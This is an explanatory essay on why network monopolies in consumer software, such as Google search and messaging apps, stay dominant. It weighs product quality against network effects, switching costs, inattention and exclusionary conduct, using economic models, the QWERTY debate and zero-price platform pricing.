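# Network monopolies in consumer software: how far product quality explains their dominance

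## What a network monopoly is, and the rival explanations for it

A handful of consumer software products hold most of their markets for years, and people disagree about why. Google's search engine is the clearest example. From January to September 2026, Google had 90.42 percent of web search worldwide and Microsoft's Bing, the runner-up, had 4.85 percent, according to MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which averages figures from the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter. Google's yearly average has stayed between 89.81 and 92.63 percent since 2010. Yet Bing is free, works in any browser, and can be reached in a few seconds. Either most people have a good reason not to switch, or something other than the merits of the two products keeps them from switching.

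Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026* (2026) explains that StatCounter's 90 percent figure is based on the visits that search engines send to about 1.5 million websites running its tracking code. The figure therefore leaves out searches that end on the results page. Google's share also varies by place and device, though its lead is very large in each case. Search Engine Journal gives it 84.13 percent in the United States, against 10.52 for Bing, and roughly 82 percent on desktop computers worldwide.

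A *network monopoly* is a product that holds most of its market and is worth more to each user the more users it has. A messaging app such as WhatsApp fits the whole definition, because a messenger with no other users is useless. Google search easily meets the first condition but only loosely meets the second, since hardly anyone picks a search engine because their friends use it. Size helps a search engine indirectly, through data and advertising money.

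### The basic terms

A *network effect* is the extra value a product gains for one person because other people use it. In a messaging app the effect is direct, because each friend who joins is one more person to write to. Belleflamme and Peitz (2016) point out in *Platforms and network effects* that users of a messenger care mainly about the people they regularly talk to, so an app full of strangers can be worth less to someone than a small one with their family on it. The effect can also be indirect. A phone's owner gains nothing directly when a stranger buys the same model, but more buyers attract app developers, whose apps make the phone more useful to everyone who has it.

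*Quality* is how well a product does what its users want, apart from how many others use it. In a messenger, that would mean clear calls and messages that arrive. Belleflamme and Peitz make the same distinction when they split a user's benefit into a stand-alone part, which does not depend on anyone else, and a part that depends on how many others take part. The distinction is harder to apply when measuring quality, because researchers have to rely on what they can observe. Some use reviewers' scores, while others use users' own ratings or the share of search results that people click. The claim that the better product won is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

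A *switching cost* is the money, time or lost data that moving to a rival costs a user. Leaving Gmail means telling the bank, the doctor and everyone else about a new address. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economic theory, distinguishes the cost of learning a new product from the cost of the move itself. Someone who returns to their old spreadsheet program doesn't have to learn it again, but does have to transfer any files again. Some of the cost may be purely psychological. Shum's 1999 study of breakfast cereal, which Farrell and Klemperer cite, estimated the implicit cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands.

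A *default* is the product that a device or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Google's browser, Chrome, sends searches typed into its address bar to Google by default. A *choice screen* removes the default and makes the user pick a product.

*Multi-homing* means using two or more competing products at once, such as WhatsApp and Signal. *Interoperability* means that users of one product can reach or work with users of another, as when a Gmail user writes to an Outlook user. Both reduce the advantage of a large network, but interoperability reduces it more, because it lets a small email provider's customers reach every other provider's customers. Farrell and Klemperer observe that large firms may prefer to be incompatible with their rivals for this reason.

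In *tipping*, a market moves to one product once enough people use it or expect others to. A parent who finds that every class at the school organises on WhatsApp will install it, which gives the next parent one more reason to do the same.

*Lock-in* is a state in which users stay with a product although they would all be better off on another. A group of friends may all prefer a rival messenger and still not switch, because nobody wants to be the first to use it alone. Economists often use the word more loosely, for any customer tied to a seller by a switching cost, and this causes confusion. Someone who stays with Gmail to save an afternoon's work faces a switching cost, but may be right to stay. Lock-in in the strict sense is much harder to prove, because one has to show that the alternative would have been better for all the users.

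### Four explanations of lasting dominance

The simplest explanation for a network monopoly is that its product is better. Eric Schmidt (2015), then Google's executive chairman, made this argument while the company was facing complaints at the European Commission. He said that "No one is stuck using Google" and that its users would leave if it stopped being useful. As evidence that size does not protect a company, he listed Yahoo, Nokia, Microsoft and BlackBerry, which had all seemed unrivalled a few years before.

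That list is good evidence that dominance can end, but weaker evidence about what sustains it, because a leader that depends on its existing users can also fall when a new kind of product makes the old network irrelevant. Schmidt seems to have expected this kind of change when he predicted that "the next Google will not do what Google does". Google's share of web search has barely changed in the eleven years since.

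A second explanation is that existing users attract new ones. People join because others are already there, or because they expect others to come. A newcomer has no users to point to, and Farrell and Klemperer argue that consumers' expectations may naturally settle on the established firm. In one of their examples, everyone knows that one firm could offer the best product whenever it wanted to, and so could win the market back after any setback. Buyers may then all rationally choose that firm, even if it never makes the best product.

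One defence of such markets is that firms compete hard at the start, with low prices and generous offers, because they know the winner will take nearly everything. Users therefore get some of the monopoly's value in advance. Economists call this competition *for* the market, as opposed to competition *in* it. Farrell and Klemperer accept that it can sometimes substitute for ordinary competition, but they think incompatibility more often weakens competition and favours whichever firm is already ahead.

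People also stay with a product for reasons unrelated to its other users. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on the choice between Google and Bing, designed around three such reasons. These are switching costs, inattention, and mistaken beliefs about the rival's quality. Inattention means that some people would not get around to changing a setting even if they strongly preferred the other product. Mistaken beliefs can last for years because a search engine is an *experience good*, a product whose quality people learn only by using it.

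The last explanation is *exclusionary conduct*, meaning anything a dominant firm does to keep rivals out other than offering a better or cheaper product. The textbook example is Microsoft in the 1990s, which put its own browser on every copy of Windows it sold to computer makers and made rival browsers technically awkward to use. The current example is Google, which pays about $26 billion a year for default positions. The legal fight over those payments is mainly about whether they exclude rivals or are just a high bid for good placement.

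### What each explanation predicts

If quality keeps the leader in place, users should start leaving soon after they notice a better rival, and the leader's share should shrink roughly as the quality gap widens. If existing users keep it there, a modestly better rival should gain almost no users, because its quality has to make up for everyone who isn't on it. The leader would typically hold its position for a long time, then lose users in a rush if enough people came to expect one. This second pattern depends heavily on how many people use several services at once, since a messenger that sits beside WhatsApp on the same phone can grow one contact at a time.

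If inertia is the cause, the rival should do badly with the leader's existing customers and much better with people choosing for the first time. Farrell and Klemperer find this in models of switching costs, where small-scale entry aimed at new customers can be easy while large-scale entry is hard. If exclusion is the cause, the rival should do well wherever the leader's contracts and technical obstacles do not apply.

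If the default changes but the products stay the same, people who use the leader because it is better should switch back within days. People who use a messenger because their friends do should also switch back, since changing the app on one phone does not move their friends. Inattentive people will keep whatever they find. So if the leader's share falls and stays down, inertia explains some of its earlier dominance, though we can't yet tell whether people stayed with the new product because they forgot to switch back or because they found they liked it.

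The exclusion and inertia explanations make the same prediction here, so they are hard to tell apart. Paying for a default helps a firm exclude rivals only if users leave the default alone. Experiments on users therefore can't show whether the firm broke the law by buying the default, and answering that question requires the contracts.

Suppose, last, that people try the rival for a couple of weeks. If the leader is better and they already knew it, their opinion doesn't change and they go back. If they had underrated the rival, their opinion of it rises and some of them stay. They have also learned to use the rival, so having to learn it no longer keeps them with the leader. But a trial by one person shows little about network effects, because someone may love the new messenger and still return to the old one, where the conversations are. Only a trial by the whole group would show whether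 they were locked in. Exclusion makes no special prediction about what happens after a trial, but it can explain why so few people ever try a rival. Allcott and colleagues tested a changed default and a paid trial on search users, and found signs of real preference, inattention and mistaken belief.

### How the explanations run together

A product's dominance can have several causes at once. Google could have the best search engine while its users overrate its lead, rarely look at the alternatives, and get Google as the default on nearly every device because Google paid for the position. The payments matter only because users tend to keep the default, and that inertia would help Google much less without the payments. Each cause can look responsible for the whole effect when examined alone. The percentage of Google's market share that comes from quality therefore has no single correct value,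 because the estimate depends on which of the other causes is removed first.

Having more users can also make a product better. Belleflamme and Peitz write that at Uber and Airbnb, more participants on both sides generate more data on reviews, reputation and location, which the companies use to match people better. Search engineers likewise learn from what people type and which results they click. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority worried in 2020 about a "catch 22", in which rivals need the data to improve but can't get it without users.

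Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to estimate how strong this loop is in practice. They found that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a standard gauge of relevance, by only a small amount, from an estimated 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this the more speculative part of their work, and it covers only data on queries and clicks, leaving out other advantages of scale, such as spreading the fixed cost of indexing the web over more users. Still, because of the loop, we can't tell from a test showing that the leader is the better product today whether its quality attracted its users or resulted from having them.

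### Where the law draws its line

United States law allows a firm to hold a monopoly it won with a superior product, but not to maintain one by shutting rivals out. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, courts follow two steps under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on monopolization. They first ask whether the firm has monopoly power, which they rarely find if it makes less than half the sales in its market. They then ask whether it gained or kept that position through improper conduct. Under the Supreme Court's 1966 *Grinnell* decision, monopolies that result from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" are lawful.

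The words "historic accident" mean that a firm that got lucky when its market tipped has broken no law. Neither has a firm whose customers are merely inattentive. Of the four explanations, only exclusion describes an offence. A judge can therefore rule for a firm without deciding that the best product won, and can rule against a firm even if its product is the best.

The boundary is less clear than the formula suggests. The legal scholar Daniel Francis objects in *Making Sense of Monopolization* that the formula contrasts "willful" pursuit of monopoly with growth through a superior product, when virtually every business wilfully pursues share, partly by making superior products. Each side in the Google search case now relies on the half of the formula that suits it. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally. Google argues on appeal that "Competition on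 the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states suing the company reply that without a ban on paying to be the default search engine, it stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

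### Which evidence answers which question

Much of the disagreement over these products comes from people answering one question with evidence that suits another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Can a better product lose, and under what conditions? | Whether those conditions hold in a real market |
| Case histories | Did a particular leader fall when a better rival came, and how fast? | What would have happened otherwise |
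| Statistical studies | Across many products, do the better-reviewed ones usually take the lead? | Whether quality caused the lead |
| Laboratory and survey experiments | Do groups stay on a worse product when all would gain by moving? | Whether people do the same with products they use every day |
| Field experiments | Who switches, and who stays, after a new default or a trial? | What happens when a whole market moves at once |
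| Court findings | What did the firm do to its rivals, and was it lawful? | How large its share would have been without that conduct |
| The young market for AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT) | Does an early lead last while the products are still changing fast? | Where the market will settle |

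## When theory says a better product can fail to win

Since the mid-1980s, economists have built models in which a better product loses to one with more users. One numerical example shows how much that result depends on the assumptions.

Suppose everyone uses one free messaging app and a free rival appears. A person's value from an app is its quality plus 8 times the share of people on it. The incumbent has quality 10 and the rival has quality 14, but the effort of switching, perhaps an evening spent transferring photos, reduces a user's value by 1. Everyone on the incumbent gets 10 + 8 = 18. Someone who switches alone gets 14 + 0 − 1 = 13, so nobody does. If everyone switched, each would get 14 + 8 − 1 = 21. Because they all stay, each user gets 3 less than they could, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

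Whether a user should move to the entrant depends on how many others they expect to move. If a share x of users moves, moving gives 13 + 8x and staying gives 18 − 8x. The two are equal when x is 5/16, or about 31 percent, so a user should move only if they expect a larger share than that to move. At 30 percent, staying is still slightly better (15.6 against 15.4). A user who expects nobody else to move would move only if the entrant's quality exceeded 19, nearly double the incumbent's.

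### Expectations that come true

The example has two stable outcomes, everyone staying or everyone moving. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, showed that more than one outcome can also arise when rival products don't work together. In their model, buyers guess how large each firm's network will be, then the firms decide how much to sell, and prices follow. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which the guesses turn out right. With incompatible products, there can be several such outcomes for the same costs and tastes. All the firms may share the market, a few may, or one may have everything. Buyers' expectation that a product will dominate can make it dominate, because they will pay more for it.

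The products in this model are equally good, and a buyer who faces two networks of the same size doesn't care which one they join. So the model explains how a firm can dominate without a better product. To explain how a worse product can dominate a better one, we have to add a quality gap, as the messaging example does.

One firm can hold the whole market only if the network effect is strong enough. Katz and Shapiro's condition is v(A) ≥ A, where A is the most anyone would pay for the product if it had no other users, and v(A) is the extra amount a buyer would pay if it had A users. They scale the market so that A is also the number of people who would pay something for the product on its own. Monopoly is therefore more likely for a product like a messenger, most of whose value comes from its other users.

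If all the products work together, however, Katz and Shapiro find only one outcome, in which the firms share the market equally and sell more in total than they would with any less compatibility. Large firms may not want compatibility, even where society as a whole would gain. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even where it costs more than it is worth. Firms can make their products compatible through a common standard, which needs every firm's consent, or through an adapter, which one firm can build alone. Honeywell did the latter in the 1960s with a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's.

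### Moving in turn

The argument so far assumes that people choose all at once. If they choose one after another and can see what the others did, they may not get stuck with the worse product. Farrell and Saloner (1985) found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that an industry won't stay stuck with an inferior standard when a better one exists, provided all the firms want the same thing and know this about each other.

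Suppose a hundred users of the old messenger choose in turn, once each, whether to move to the new app. If the first 99 have moved, the last user gets 21 by moving and barely more than 10 by staying, so moves too. The 99th user can predict that and also moves. The same reasoning applies to each earlier user, back to the first, who moves despite starting out alone.

This chain depends on users knowing one another's preferences. Suppose the first user isn't sure that the others like the new app as much. Switching gives the first user 21 if the others follow and 13 if they don't, while staying gives 18. Switching is the better choice only if the first user is more than 62.5 percent sure of being followed. Farrell and Saloner found that incomplete information can leave an industry with the worse standard, which they called *excess inertia*. They also discussed how far the firms could solve the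 problem by talking to each other.

A year later, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner 1986) examined markets where change has to be gradual because many people already have the old product. The first people on the new product bear most of the burden of incompatibility because they spend the longest time there with few others. Even a newcomer with nothing to transfer gets 14 from the new messenger and 18 from the old one. Newcomers would choose the entrant only if they expected 25 percent of people to be on it, and existing users would need to expect 31 percent. In this example, the network is a much bigger obstacle than the switching cost.

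Network effects can also work against the incumbent, leading users to switch when they would be better off staying. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess momentum*. It can happen because people who switch ignore the loss to those they leave behind. If the entrant's quality is lowered to 10.5 and everyone moves, each person gets 17.5, less than the 18 they had. But if they all expect the others to go, they will all move, because staying behind alone gives only 10.

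Firms can use timing to their advantage. Farrell and Saloner show that an incumbent's temporary price cut can keep an entrant out permanently, because the customers it attracts make the incumbent's network larger. Announcing a product early can also affect adoption. Farrell and Klemperer cite Dranove and Gandal's finding that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, delayed the adoption of DVD players.

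### Early luck

In a 1989 article on competing technologies, the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market that starts with no leader. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind prefers the first technology and the other prefers the second, but every sale makes a technology more attractive to later buyers. Suppose each buyer values their favourite 4 units more than the other, and each existing user adds 0.01 units to a product's value. Once one product is more than 400 users ahead, even people who like the other one better will choose the leader, so the lead only grows. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, the lead changes like a running tally of coin tosses. One product will eventually get 400 users ahead, after about 160,000 arrivals on average, and chance decides which one.

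Arthur also considered technologies that improve with use at different speeds. The one that would have been better in the long run can lose because early buyers sensibly choose the one that is better at the time. Farrell and Klemperer call the general problem "excess early power", meaning that early adopters' tastes count for more than those of later adopters. Competition for the market can offset this, but only if the firms that expect to do well later have the money and foresight to court early buyers.

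In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) object to the role of chance in the model. They argue that entrepreneurs design products to solve particular problems and that other entrepreneurs keep looking for ways to displace the leader, so lock-in should be shorter than the model implies. This is a fair criticism of the coin tosses, but it weakens the underlying mechanism less, because an entrepreneur with a better product still has to overcome the 400-user lead.

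### Why people wait for others

In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, each user has one chance to move to a new product. Real users of a messenger can always move next week instead, and the main result of *Should I stay or should I go?* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2021) is that this option to wait makes the incumbent safer. In its model, chances to move reach each user at random moments, for example when an advertisement or a friend mentions the new product, and the user can take the chance or wait for another. An earlier version, *Migration between Platforms* (2020), compares such users to pedestrians beside a street with slow traffic, who could safely cross together but would each prefer somebody else to step out first.

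Biglaiser and colleagues assume that there are no switching costs and that, where users might either all move or all stay, they are optimistic and expect a move. Both assumptions favour the entrant, but users may still fail to move. An early mover gives up most of the old network and gets little in return until the others arrive, so each user may be better off letting others go first, and if everyone waits, nobody moves. The entrant does better with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because users who refuse it can't move later.

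Whether the entrant can succeed depends heavily on how people hear about it. If both products have network effects of equal strength b, and the entrant's lead in quality is k, the entrant can succeed when (b + k)/2b is at least as large as the incumbent's advantage, measured as a number between 0 and 1. In the messaging example, without the switching cost, (b + k)/2b is (8 + 4)/16 = 0.75. If people are patient and steady advertising is their only prompt to move, the incumbent's advantage is 0.5, so the entrant succeeds.

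Word of mouth changes that because it starts very slowly. At first hardly anyone is on the new product to talk about it, so the first users spend a long time nearly alone. The more people learn of the product by word of mouth rather than advertising, the closer the incumbent's advantage gets to 1. In the messaging example, the advantage passes 0.75 when people see advertisements at less than about one thirty-fifth of the rate at which they meet other users. At that point nobody moves to the new app, even though all of them would prefer it.

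The entrant does even worse when people who know about it can switch at any time, because they have no reason to hurry. Biglaiser and colleagues show that people then switch only if they would be better off doing so even if nobody else did. In the example, this requires an entrant quality above 18, even with no switching cost. They rule out the case in which everybody agrees to switch together on a later date. As an illustration of the theory rather than a finding about search, they suggest that this may help explain Google's position. A rival search engine would improve with more users' data, but anyone who knows about it can wait until it has improved.

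An entrant can get around the problem by limiting the number of places, since the fear of being left on the old product gives people a reason to move early. It can also start with a group that likes the new product much more than others do. If the average quality gap is still 4, but half the users see a lead of 10 and the other half mildly dislike the entrant, at −2, the keen half gains by moving even alone. With steady advertising and no switching cost, the others start to move once a quarter of all users have gone, provided they expect everyone else to follow. If they don't expect this, the market can split. Biglaiser and colleagues see something like this in the rise of Facebook, which began with Ivy League undergraduates and left Myspace with a niche in music and art.

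Biglaiser and colleagues contrast this with Google+, which Google launched against Facebook in 2011 and closed in 2019, and with GitHub, the site where programmers share code. When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, the European Commission approved the deal partly because developers were "willing and able to switch to other platforms". In the model, the difference could come from how users learn about alternatives, since programmers read the same news sites. This reading is plausible, but Biglaiser and colleagues chose the cases after the outcomes were known. They also say they know of no econometric evidence on the size or causes of incumbency advantage.

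### Changing one assumption at a time

With the original numbers, including the switching cost, full interoperability between the two apps gives everyone the network benefit of 8 whichever app they use. A lone switcher then gets 14 + 8 − 1 = 21, compared with 18 for staying, and so moves without waiting for anyone else. If only a fraction of the benefit carries across, perhaps because texts get through but group calls don't, the lone switcher gains only when that fraction is above 62.5 percent. A rule that opened up only text messages could therefore leave the market unchanged.

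Suppose users can multi-home, and running both apps lowers a user's payoff by 2. A user who adds the entrant can still reach everyone on the old app. If they also enjoy the new app's full quality, their payoff is 14 + 8 − 1 − 2 = 19, against 18 with the old app alone, so they add the entrant. Once about three-quarters of people have done so, the old app's remaining contacts are no longer worth the 2 lost by keeping it, and users start to delete it.

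But much of a messenger's quality comes out only in conversation, and a call to someone on the old app sounds no better than before. If the better quality is available only with people who also have the new app, the first person to add it gets 10 + 8 − 1 − 2 = 15, so adding it isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile only once 75 percent of people have adopted it, compared with 31 percent in the original example. Those who keep both apps remain reachable on the old one, so the people who never moved lose nothing by staying. Biglaiser and colleagues assume that the first person to use both products is worse off than someone who stays put, and they find that multi-homing then reduces the incumbent's advantage without removing it. Multi-homing should do more for a rival whose features don't depend on who else uses them, such as a photo editor or a search engine.

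If there is no network effect, the incumbent is worth 10 and the entrant 14 − 1 = 13, and everybody moves.

The last change is that people may underestimate the entrant's quality. If they think it is 12 when it is really 14, they need to expect 44 percent of people to move before they will. If they think it is 10.5, they won't want to move either alone or as a group, even without any network effect, because they expect 9.5 from moving and 10 from staying. In a survey they would say they were satisfied, though each would be better off by 3 on the entrant's product. New users could correct the mistake by trying it, but there may be too few of them. Biglaiser and colleagues cite a 1997 model by Choi in which people experiment too little with a new technology because the first to try it may be stranded if others don't follow.

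| Assumption | What a lone user expects from the entrant | Staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13 | 18 | Stays unless about 31 percent are expected to move |
| Full interoperability | 21 | 18 | Moves |
| Both apps at an extra cost of 2, with the entrant's quality enjoyed in full | 19 | 18 | Adds the entrant |
| Both apps at an extra cost of 2, with the entrant's quality available only with others who have it | 15 | 18 | Stays unless 75 percent are expected to add it |
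| No network effect | 13 | 10 | Moves |
| Users think the entrant's quality is 12 | 11 | 18 | Stays unless about 44 percent are expected to move |
| No network effect, and users think the quality is 10.5 | 9.5 | 10 | Stays, though moving would give 13 |

### When quality wins

These cases depend on the quality gap g, the strength of the network effect n, and the switching cost s. A group gains by moving when g is greater than s, but a lone user gains only when g is greater than n + s. In the example, g must be greater than 1 for the group to gain and greater than 9 for the lone user.

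If the quality gap g is below 1, users are right to stay, and the incumbent's survival is not a sign of lock-in. If the gap is above 9, the better product wins whatever people expect others to do, as long as they know it is better. Between 1 and 9, the outcome depends on what people expect others to do, and they switch only if they expect at least a share (n + s − g)/2n of people to move. A modest improvement in the entrant's quality lowers that share but may have no visible effect. If the gap grows from 4 to 6, for example, the required share falls from 31 to 19 percent, but an entrant that people expect to fail still fails.

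The better product can still win in this middle range if the products interoperate well enough, if people can see one another's choices and are confident that they agree, or if some users care enough about the difference to adopt it first. An entrant could also make up the shortfall by paying each user a little more than 5, but if the products are already free, it would have to hand out money, which is itself a problem.

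### The QWERTY keyboard as a test case

In 1985 the economist Paul David offered the typewriter keyboard as a real example of the middle range. He argued that QWERTY became the standard through small historical accidents, such as a prominent contest won by an unusually good typist who happened to use a QWERTY machine. In his account, the layout then survived even though the one that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1936 was better. A typist who switched would have had to retrain and would then have struggled on other people's machines, and typing schools taught the layout that most offices had.

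Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be much worse. Farrell and Klemperer report that the pair considered the technical evidence mixed or weak, and compatible with a gap of perhaps a few percent. With a gap that small, a trained typist might be right not to retrain even if it made no difference which keyboard other people used. The two sides therefore agree on much of the logic but disagree about the size of g.

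The measurements comparing the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards are poor. A 1944 study by the United States Navy reported that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved eleven times as fast as those who practised on QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay note that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees from the design, conducted and wrote up the study. In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the federal government, found the Dvorak group less accurate, and advised against a change. Galbraith and Kay call this study carefully controlled and unbiased, but its sample is small, a flaw they criticise in other keyboard studies.

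QWERTY was made for the first typewriters, in which metal bars swung up to print the letters and neighbouring bars tended to jam when struck in quick succession. Kay went through the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* and counted the words containing letter pairs whose bars sat side by side. There were 146 with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY was a deliberate and clever design for the 1870s, which weakens David's story of accidents. It is not evidence about typists after 1900, when newer machines had made the arrangement of the bars much less important. QWERTY outlived the main reason for its design, as one would expect from David's account, but whether its survival left anyone worse off is still disputed.

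New typists provide a better test because they have no old habit to unlearn, so their switching cost is zero. Farrell and Klemperer reason that if Dvorak's layout is better at all, only the network effect can keep new typists from choosing it. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY slows them by 5 percent, then sharing everyone else's layout must be worth at least 1 percent of their earnings to them. That seems a lot for people who mostly use their own keyboard. Farrell and Klemperer also find it hard to believe that QWERTY's disadvantage is close to zero, since minor variants of it dominate in several languages with different letter patterns.

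Galbraith and Kay reach the opposite conclusion. Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout with a free program and almost nobody does, which they take as a sign that the gain is tiny. But computers come with QWERTY already set, and many people have never tried another layout or heard that they could. Inattention and mistaken beliefs would also lead few people to switch, and neither side's evidence rules them out.

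On balance, Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about QWERTY. The evidence fits a small quality gap between QWERTY and its rivals at least as well as a large one, and it doesn't support the textbook claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard. This removes the standard example for the theory but doesn't refute it, because the theory predicts that a slightly better layout will fail to replace the existing one. Testing the theory requires a known quality gap, which is easier to get in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets it, than from historical evidence about office typing.

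## Why free products so often end up dominant

The new messenger in the earlier example could have won people over by paying each person a little more than 5. In most markets a newcomer does something similar by cutting its price. But Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and nearly all their rivals charge users nothing, so a newcomer has no price to cut.

### Why firms give software away

Once a firm has written a program, an extra copy costs almost nothing. Running a service such as search for one more person does cost something, so a firm that charges users nothing has to earn money in another way. The OECD's *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018), a background note for competition officials, lists the usual ways. A firm can sell advertisers access to its users, or collect data that it sells or uses to improve its products. It can also try to sell free users an upgrade or a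 related product later. Some start-ups give a product away mainly to build a user base that a larger firm will want to buy.

A *two-sided platform* is a product that serves two groups, such as users and advertisers, and sets a price for each. Rochet and Tirole (*Two-Sided Markets*, 2005) add that the split of the total price between the groups has to matter. With a sales tax, it makes little difference whether the state bills the shop or the shopper, because the shop adjusts its price. People searching the web don't bargain with advertisers over the cost of a search, so it matters a lot which of them the search engine bills.

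In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003), the two economists had already worked out how a monopoly platform should split the price of each interaction, such as a card payment. With users and advertisers as the two groups, c as the platform's cost, and p as each group's price, the platform earns most when

p(users) + p(advertisers) − c = p(users) / e(users) = p(advertisers) / e(advertisers)

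Here e is the percentage of a group's demand that the platform loses when it raises that group's price by 1 percent. Suppose an interaction costs the platform 30 cents, and e is 0.5 for users and 2 for advertisers. The most profitable prices are then 10 cents for users and 40 for advertisers. At those prices, one more cent would drive away about 5 percent of either group, so the platform gains nothing by shifting the charge from one to the other. If the first cent charged to users would drive away a larger percentage of them than one more cent would drive away of advertisers, the platform should make the product free for users.

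Mark Armstrong's 2006 model has two platforms competing for both groups. In the version that Belleflamme and Peitz set out, everyone uses only one platform, and the pricing rule is

user's fee = cost of serving the user + markup − user's value to the other group

Two competing platforms can each charge a markup because some people prefer one to the other and won't leave over a small price difference. But each extra user also lets a platform earn more from the other group it serves, and competing platforms pass that money on to the user through a lower price.

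Suppose a user costs 3 dollars a year to serve and brings in 40 dollars from advertisers. If the two platforms are so alike that neither can charge a markup, competition would push each to pay people 37 dollars a year to use it. With a markup of 10 dollars, each platform would still pay users 27 dollars a year. Users would pay a fee only if the markup were above 37 dollars.

Either side of a platform can be the free one. Rochet and Tirole (2003) note that video game console makers treat gamers as a loss leader and earn their money from royalties on games. Microsoft did the reverse with Windows, charging users and giving software developers tools and support. Peitz and Sato (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, show that competing platforms may subsidise opposite sides of the same market.

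### Where the 37 dollars go

Platforms rarely pay their users, and Choi and Jeon (2019) explain why in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints*. If Google paid a small sum for each search, some people would search at random all day, or write a program to do it for them. Advertisers would get nothing from those searches and would stop paying for them. Credit card companies can offer cashback because the bank earns a fee on each purchase, so customers earn the reward only by bringing in money. Jenkins, Jevons and Mell (2021), in *Competing for Free*, also cite cashback and bundled offers as workable negative prices, but find them harder to arrange when users provide data or attention instead of money. They add that any move away from a zero price, up or down, may bring transaction costs that discourage switching.

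The price therefore tends to stop at zero, and the platform has 37 dollars per user that users would otherwise have gained through competition. It can spend the money on a better product, which is how competition for users should work when firms can't compete on price. It can also pay phone makers and browser companies for distribution, which avoids the problem of fake searches, and keep whatever is left as profit. Choi and Jeon note that search engines compete mainly through payments for distribution, and Google's payments for default positions are the largest example.

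How much a company invests in quality depends on whether users would leave a worse product. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) gives an example of a single platform choosing how much to invest in quality. With no advertising, it chooses a quality of 1.25. As advertising revenue per user rises, the chosen quality falls to about 1.11, and once that revenue passes 0.37, the platform cuts quality to zero and gives the product away to everyone. The platform invested in quality because people would pay more for a better product, so it has no reason to invest when nobody pays. The example leaves out rivals, so it shows what can happen to a free product whose users have no alternative. Even without rivals, if the platform also bears a cost for each user it serves, quality rises at first as advertising revenue grows and falls only later.

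### Tying as a way around the floor

The zero floor on prices also gives a firm with a monopoly in another market a reason to practice *tying*, which means selling one product only together with another. Economists of the Chicago school argued that a monopolist gains nothing by tying a worse product to its monopoly product, because customers will take the bundle only if its price is low enough to make up for the worse part. Choi and Jeon show that this argument can fail when the second product earns advertising money and prices can't go below zero.

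Suppose a firm has a monopoly on an operating system worth 100 dollars a year to each user. It also offers a free app, but a rival's app is worth 10 dollars more to each user. Either app earns 37 dollars per user from advertisers, after costs. If the firm sells its products separately, everyone pays 100 dollars for the operating system and 10 dollars for the rival's app. The monopolist can't pay people to use its own app instead, so the rival earns 47 dollars per user.

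Now the monopolist ties its app to the operating system, so people must choose between the bundle and the rival's app. The rival cuts its price from $10 to zero and cannot go lower. The monopolist can then sell the bundle for $90, because the $10 discount makes up for the worse app, and it earns $37 more from advertisers. If the rival could pay users $37 each, the monopolist would have to cut the bundle's price to $53, and tying would lose money.

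| Case | Monopolist charges | Rival's price | Monopolist earns per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | 100 for the system, 0 for its app | 10 | 100 |
| Tied, no price below zero | 90 for both | 0 | 127 |
| Tied, prices below zero possible | 53 for both | −37 | 90 |

So the worse app can take the whole market even though both apps cost users nothing extra and there is no network effect. Users in this example gain 10 dollars because tying forced the rival to stop charging. Choi and Jeon attribute that gain to their assumption that all users are alike. If tastes differed, the rival might already have been giving its app away, and tying would not make it cheaper. They had Microsoft's media player and Google's contracts with phone makers in mind, but they state that the rival's better quality is an assumption of the model, not a judgement on Google's products.

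### When free helps the better product, and when it protects the leader

Free products are easy to try, which matters for search engines because people can judge one only by using it. Someone curious about a new search engine can use it for a week without paying and keep the old one. When products have a price, the second-best can also survive by being cheaper. If the best search engine cost 50 dollars a year, one that was nearly as good could attract customers at 30. When both are free, anyone who thinks the first is slightly better has no reason to choose the second. A small lead in quality can therefore make one firm dominant in a market where products are free, even without a network effect.

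A newcomer can't undercut a free product to win over people who doubt that its own is as good, so its product has to be visibly better, or at least different in a way that some people care about. It also has to pay for development before the advertising money arrives. Suppose developing a competitive search engine costs 500 million dollars a year, whatever the number of users, and each user brings in 37 dollars a year in advertising. A leader with 100 million users earns 3.7 billion dollars a year. A newcomer with 2 million users earns 74 million and loses 426 million, and it needs about 13.5 million users to break even.

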